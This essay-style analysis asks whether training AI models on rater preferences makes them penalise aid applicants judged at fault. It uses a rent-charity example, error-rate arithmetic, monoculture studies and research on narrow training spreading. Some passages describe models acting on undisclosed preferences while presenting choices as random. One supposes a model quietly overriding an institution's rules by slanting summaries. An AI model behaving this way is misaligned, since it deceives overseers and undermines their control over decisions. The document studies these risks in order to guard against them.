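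*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has rules against moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and against being preachy, condescending or quick to assume bad intentions. Businesses that build on Claude can't instruct it to demean users against their wishes. If the fired tenant asks Claude for a letter to the landlord, adding a remark about drinking would break these rules.

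They also cover a user who asks about fault directly. In one example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't deceive them, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared. Similarly, it could truthfully tell the fired tenant that they lost the job because of the missed shifts, without dwelling on it.

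Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to treat each reply as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Imagine 1,000 people who write that they were fired for drinking. Some are severely dependent on alcohol, some started after a bereavement, and some were careless. A reproach that the careless might deserve would also go to everyone else. This is a good practical argument against volunteering a reproach, whether or not desert exists.

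The rules are less helpful for dividing money. When a charity's model reads the tenants' letters, the charity gives the instructions and the tenants are third parties. Claude should still give weight to their interests, and "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" is on a list of values for it to balance. But a luck egalitarian and a defender of neutrality both believe that their own split treats the tenants fairly, so the list gives Claude no basis for choosing between them.

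OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. According to *Introducing the Model Spec*, the defaults in the first version included assuming good intentions, encouraging fairness and kindness, and not trying to change anyone's mind. A later revision strengthened the wording from encouraging fairness to upholding it, as thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and honesty about what the model can do.

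OpenAI's most relevant statement for the tenants is in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question its fairness. An unexplained award of $300 doesn't allow that, because the fired tenant would have to know that the drinking counted, and how much, before they could object.

Rules about tone may not change what a model awards people. Suppose that without any rule, 60% of raters prefer a reply that scolds the fired tenant, and that a rule against lecturing reduces this to 20%. With β at 0.5 and a 50:50 start, the final model scolds 6% of the time instead of 69%. Now suppose that raters compare two equally polite replies, one with an equal split and one that gives the fired tenant $300. The rule against lecturing gives them no reason to change their preference, so if 60% prefer the unequal split,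 the model still chooses it 69% of the time. The model would politely give the fired tenant less, and developers who judged it by reading its replies would probably think they had solved the problem.

### Testing each stage of training for fault

None of the studies described so far compares base and post-trained models on responsibility cues. To do this, researchers would need copies of one model saved after each stage of training, and a task that a base model can do even if it doesn't follow instructions. They could write minutes of a charity meeting that describe two tenants and stop just before the trustees name the one who gets the last grant, then measure the probability the model gives each name. They would rotate the tenants' names and order, and state in the minutes that both have the same needs and prospects.

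The hiring study shows why the test needs a comparison with some other relevant fact. If post-training makes a model more sensitive to everything, its sensitivity to fault will grow too. The researchers could therefore also vary the date of a tenant's court hearing. In this invented example, the numbers show how much each fact changes the logarithm of a tenant's odds of getting the grant:

| | Base model | After example answers | After raters' comparisons |
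|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant was at fault | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| The hearing is a month later | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Training on the example answers tripled both effects, which suggests that the model simply became better at the task. Training on the raters' comparisons then tripled the effect of fault again but increased the effect of the hearing date by only a third, which suggests that the larger increase for fault came from the raters or from something in the replies they compared.

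The last stage changed the log odds by 0.6. If β was 0.5, this requires a reward gap of 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would learn that gap if about 57% of raters preferred the reply that favours the blameless tenant. Researchers could test for this gap by scoring matched replies with the reward model. They could also repeat the last stage without any comparisons that involve fault. If the effect then stayed near −0.3, those comparisons would be the likely cause of the change, and a majority of 57% would have been enough to triple the penalty.

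## What could go wrong when a standard of desert is trained in

If a slight majority of raters can triple a penalty that nobody planned, a developer could also create one on purpose. It might do so because its staff agree with Cohen that people should bear some of the bad consequences of their genuine choices. Even people who share that view have reasons to worry about the result, and training a model to ignore fault carries risks too.

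### Mistakes about who is at fault

To apply the standard, the model has to judge from a few lines whether a tenant chose freely, knew the risk and had any alternative. Suppose 1,000 people apply for rent money, 20% of them are at fault by the developer's standard, and the model classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would label 320 people at fault, and 160 of them would not be.

| | Marked at fault | Not marked | Total |
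|---|---|---|---|
| At fault | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Blameless | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

If 20% of applicants are at fault and a model classifies 80% of each group correctly, half of the people it marks as at fault will be blameless. There are four times as many blameless applicants, so wrongly marking 20% of them produces as many marks as correctly marking 80% of the rest. A model that never marked anyone would also be right 80% of the time. For 90% of the marks to be correct, the model would have to classify about 97% of each group correctly. If only 10% of applicants were at fault, 69% of the people the original model marked would be blameless.

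Nobody has measured how accurately models judge fault in real requests for aid, partly because the truth is hard to establish. In Yu and colleagues' study of responsibility and blame, the best model matched 58% of experts' labels, although it had to choose among four levels instead of two. Missing facts can change these judgments. In the kidney stories, Hosseini and colleagues found that models held patients much less responsible when the patients could not have known the risk, and a letter asking for help with rent seldom mentions what the writer knew.

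The emotion in a letter can also affect a model's judgment. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional framing to claims about justice that were already labelled reasonable or unreasonable. Compassion raised one small model's average rating of the unreasonable claims by 1.47 points and lowered another's by 1.48. The same heartfelt letter could therefore help a tenant at one charity and hurt them at another that uses a different model.

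Human caseworkers also make mistakes, and they face the same base rates. A charity can limit the damage by keeping the penalty small, or by checking each mark before acting on it. If a second reader with the same accuracy made independent mistakes, both readers would mark 128 people who were at fault and 32 who were blameless. The blameless share of those marked would fall from 50% to 20%, but 72 of the 200 people at fault would escape the penalty. Someone who thinks it is worse to refuse a blameless tenant than to help a careless one would accept that trade. But the second reader has to be independent, and the same model reading the same letter again would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

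### The same answer everywhere

Suppose a blameless tenant facing eviction applies to five funds, any of which could prevent it. If each fund has its own screener, and each screener has an independent 20% chance of marking the tenant at fault, all five will make that mistake about once in 3,000 cases. If the funds share a model that has the same error rate and always gives the same answer about the same tenant, all five will make it in one case in five. Researchers use the term "outcome homogenisation" for the same people getting the same result from many institutions because the institutions rely on the same system.

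*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of this problem in real decisions. The paper covers 4.2 million job applications that employers screened between 2018 and 2022 with algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scores how applicants play online games. The algorithms rejected an average of 41.8% of applications. If they had made independent decisions at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have failed all four screenings, but 10% did. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% failed all ten. The 3% is a rough calculation, but the paper's more careful comparison, which uses the rejection rate for each position, also found more repeated failure than chance would produce.

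They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. But the experimenters had made the fictional applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant may be rejected everywhere even when the screeners have nothing in common. The pymetrics algorithms also weren't language models, and the study didn't examine fault. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models' errors are strongly correlated, so funds that bought from competing companies might still turn away the same tenant.

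The best reply is Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms employers use. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, so a candidate rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by all of them. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan concede that several different algorithms can contain more information than one, though a single system that combined them could do at least as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which models a hiring market mathematically, also concludes that algorithmic monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

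This reply is right about the rent funds as long as they spend all their money, because five funds with 100 grants between them will help 100 tenants under any standard. But if a fund refuses everyone its model judges undeserving and keeps the leftover money, a shared standard leads to more evictions. Advice isn't scarce, so nobody gains when every chatbot gives the same tenant a worse answer. Even when the number of grants is fixed, a shared mistake puts the same blameless tenant last in every queue. The shared standard may also be more one-sided than the public's, since training on raters' choices can amplify a majority view.

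### A narrow lesson that spreads

Training meant to teach one habit can change others. Wu, Li and colleagues reported an example in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026). They trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, but they hardly ever named it. The models then answered a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief in the study.

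Training made the models choose the reply that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question it hadn't covered. Some of these questions were about why an event had happened, and judgments of desert usually begin with that question. The training also changed how the models judged other people about as much as it changed how they described themselves. Between 44% and 88% of the shift remained when the models answered as ordinary assistants or without any assigned role.

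Models trained to sound incapable also replied "I don't know" to unrelated factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained to sound capable, although both versions could answer them. By analogy, if a developer trained a model to screen rent requests using remarks such as "he should have seen it coming", the same attitude might appear in its medical advice. However, Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, not about desert. The models also didn't start to misbehave in general, and the effect weakened when the training data included neutral reactions or reactions based on a second belief.

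*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, October 2026) is closer to the subject because it concerns what models assume about people. The researchers trained copies of one model on different sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use chatbots. Each set described the same tasks but gave the users different motives. The copy that had read about exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. Despite this suspicion, it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did. Even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

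Kumar and colleagues also trained copies on emotional stories about good and bad fortune that was nobody's fault. Those copies didn't become suspicious, so the cause seems to be what the text implies about people's motives rather than its gloomy tone. A dataset for teaching desert would have to contain many people who brought trouble on themselves. But carelessness is much milder than exploitation, and nobody has tested whether stories about careless tenants have a similar effect. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which narrow training on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy led to behaviour resembling antisocial behaviour in humans.

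A model trained to judge desert might also come to assume that people generally get what they deserve, which psychologists call "belief in a just world". This belief can make misfortune look like evidence of fault. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen gave eight models a survey that asks whether fortune and misfortune are deserved, fall mostly on the undeserving, or follow no moral pattern. The paper's text gives no figure for how often models chose "deserved", but it reports that all eight called political and economic systems unfair. When the models answered as philosophers, the share choosing "unjust" or "random" for the world as a whole was among the results that changed most.

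None of this suggests that current models believe in a just world. But a model can call the economy unfair and still give less money to someone who drank, so the fired tenant could still receive less. In the same study, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B described the world as less good and less safe than the base version did. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suspect that learning to anticipate harm made its descriptions more negative, but with one pair of models they can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

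### Punishing for its own sake

A model could learn to impose penalties even when they do no good. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, calls an agent spiteful if it wants to frustrate other people's preferences as an end in itself. This includes wanting to harm wrongdoers whether or not doing so deters anyone. People often take revenge when they gain nothing by it, so a model that learns from their behaviour or ratings could come to want revenge without regard to the purpose that punishment normally serves. The report relies on arguments rather than experiments. Many people who believe in desert would reject the comparison with spite, because they want a fair division rather than anyone's suffering.

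*Outraged AI* (2025) gives some reason for concern. In its experiments, language models and people played games in which they could pay to punish someone for dividing money unfairly. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people. People punished more as the split became less fair, but the models' rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed about level up to 20:10. The cost of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than people's. A screening model that behaved the same way would penalise one missed shift almost as heavily as twenty.

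In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played a game in which members of a group could contribute to a common pool and then pay to punish one another. Players who had contributed more received more punishment. The paper treats this as a secondary observation that needs replication, and the game did not involve aid, so it is weak evidence about how models would judge who deserves help with rent.

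Some penalties have a purpose, such as deterrence or saving money for someone else. A charity could test whether its model imposes penalties that have none by telling it that the $1,000 expires tonight, that $500 would keep each tenant housed, and that nobody will learn how the fund divided the money. If the model still gave the fired tenant $300 and let $200 expire, which would benefit no one, its standard would have become much closer to retribution than to luck egalitarianism.

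### Sounding neutral while acting on fault

A rule against lecturing can stop a model from reproaching people in its replies while it still awards them less. Betley and colleagues point out that training may miss this kind of bias because it usually scores one answer at a time, and the bias is visible only when someone compares answers to matched prompts.

Their experiments show that a model's preferences can bias a choice it is asked to make at random. They asked models to choose randomly between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had separately said they preferred, even when they could have used a clock to randomise, and mostly presented the choice as random. A model asked to toss a coin between the two tenants could similarly favour the one who was laid off. A charity can easily avoid this by drawing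 lots with ordinary software.

Equal awards don't guarantee equal treatment. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A charity's model that favoured a laid-off tenant over another applicant might award both $500 but try harder to reach the laid-off tenant's landlord when a payment failed. An audit of the awards alone wouldn't show the difference.

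These experiments show that models can act on a preference without disclosing it, but they don't show that training against reproach causes the concealment. The biases were often small, and some were easy to remove. Coding agents gave higher grades to text labelled as the work of a more capable model. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. A developer might therefore be able to remove the problem through training if it checks with disguised pairs as well as obvious ones.

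### Risks of training in neutrality

#### Ignoring conduct that matters

A fund needs to notice if an applicant has twice claimed rent for a flat that doesn't exist. Someone who asks a chatbot about lending money to a brother needs advice that considers the brother's repayment record. Most defenders of neutrality would agree, because they object to penalizing people for past faults, not to every use of the past as evidence.

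Teaching a model that distinction may be difficult. Suppose the training data contains hundreds of equal splits between laid-off and fired tenants. The model could learn to impose no penalty for fault, to ignore drinking altogether, or to divide everything equally. Given what Wu and colleagues found, a developer shouldn't assume that it will learn the narrowest of these lessons.

The copy that Kumar and colleagues trained on stories about helpful users shows how goodwill might go too far. In a trust game, it could send up to $10 to another player, who received triple the amount sent and could return some of it. After a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the player had given little back, it still sent $4.30 on average, while the copy trained on stories about exploitative users sent almost nothing. Oddly, after a record of only three such exchanges, both sent nothing. Kumar and colleagues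 note that sending money may have reflected generosity rather than misplaced trust, but a charity couldn't afford to be very generous in this way to people who defraud it.

A developer could reduce the risk by including contrasting examples. In one, the charity pays the landlord directly and the tenant's drinking makes no difference. In another, the same tenant asks for help to become a delivery driver, and the drinking clearly matters.

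#### Overriding legitimate rules

A neutral model might also replace an institution's standard with its own. Most models in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney study preferred a random draw, but they had no official rule to follow, so this doesn't show that models would disobey one. If a transplant centre gives lower priority to patients who have started drinking again, a model with a strong habit of neutrality could ignore the rule or, less visibly, summarise a patient's record so that the rule doesn't seem to apply.

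Neutrality may harm the person it is supposed to protect. A chatbot that treats the reason for a dismissal as irrelevant may overlook the misconduct rules for unemployment benefits and tell a tenant who was fired to expect payments that never arrive. The tenant may then miss the deadline for other help.

Developers can reply that neutrality should be only a default, which a lawful rule overrides. The model could then apply the rule and tell staff that it seems unfair. This protects the institution's authority, but a defender of neutrality would rightly object that it exposes the fired tenant to every harsh rule a charity adopts.

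#### Misleading people who expect a judgment to guide the decision

If a doctor asks whether a patient is responsible for heavy drinking and a model answers "definitely yes", the doctor may take that as advice to give the kidney to someone else. That would misread most of the models in the kidney study, which held the patient responsible but still preferred a random choice. Extended reasoning widened the gap between the two answers, which makes this misreading more likely.

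A charity could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose its staff ask a model to rate each tenant's responsibility from 1 to 5, then cut the award of anyone who scores 4 or more. The model might have split the money equally if staff had asked it to divide the money itself, but its ratings now produce unequal awards. A model trained to avoid finding fault could lead to the opposite mistake. It might give everyone a 2, and staff would wrongly believe that it had considered the drinking and found a good excuse.

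The simplest remedy is not to ask for a rating that no rule uses. If staff need one anyway, the reply should make clear whether the model is also recommending a different award.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rule limited to one domain | Spread to other tasks | Training may carry the rule beyond its domain |
| Criteria that the deployer sets and publishes | Uniformity and overridden rules | The deployer may choose a cruel rule or keep the default |
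| Stated reasons | Factual mistakes | The reasons may leave out what affected the decision |
| Appeal to a person | Mistakes about fault | It helps only people who appeal |
| Tests before release | Spread, concealment and pointless punishment | They miss whatever the testers didn't think of |

A rule for rent money is easier to contain if the charity puts it in the model's instructions than if the developer trains it in, because the instructions apply only within the charity's own system, while a trained standard reaches all of the developer's customers. Instructions can still have broad effects. When Wu and colleagues described a belief in the prompt rather than training it in, the most effective wording moved answers at other levels by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

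Outcomes also vary more when each charity writes its own criteria. A tenant who fails one fund's test may pass another's, and both funds can explain their rules to donors. That benefit disappears if most charities accept the standard that came with the model. Publishing the criteria lets people object to a cruel rule, though it doesn't ensure that anyone will change it.

Reasons are most useful when they are specific. A tenant who is told "We reduced your award by $200 because you missed shifts through drinking" can correct the fund, for instance if the real cause was a cancelled bus route, but has nothing to correct if told only that the fund considered all the circumstances. Even a specific reason can be incomplete, so it can't replace comparing matched requests.

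Appeals can leave many mistakes uncorrected. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the model wrongly marked 160 people. If half of them appeal and a person corrects nine in ten of those cases, that fixes 72 of the mistakes and leaves 88. Some people with good cases will not appeal, because an appeal about fault can require the shameful disclosures that Wolff objected to. If staff reviewed all 320 marks instead of waiting for appeals, they would correct 144 of the mistakes at the same accuracy. They should read each letter before they see the model's verdict, or they may just agree with it.

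Before release, a developer should compare its desert-trained model with one trained on similar letters that contain no standard of desert. Otherwise, it may blame the standard for changes that any retraining would have caused. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that training on risky financial advice, compared with training on prudent advice, shifted a measure of self-interest by 41 percentage points in a Llama model and a marginal 6 points in a Qwen model. But even training on correct advice lowered a Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points compared with the original model.

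A developer's average result can also hide a problem at one institution. Across all the positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a gap within the four-fifths guideline that American regulators use. But about 11% of the individual positions fell outside the guideline for Black applicants. Each charity should test the model with its own instructions and letters, because a harsh result at one fund and a lenient one at another could average out to no penalty.
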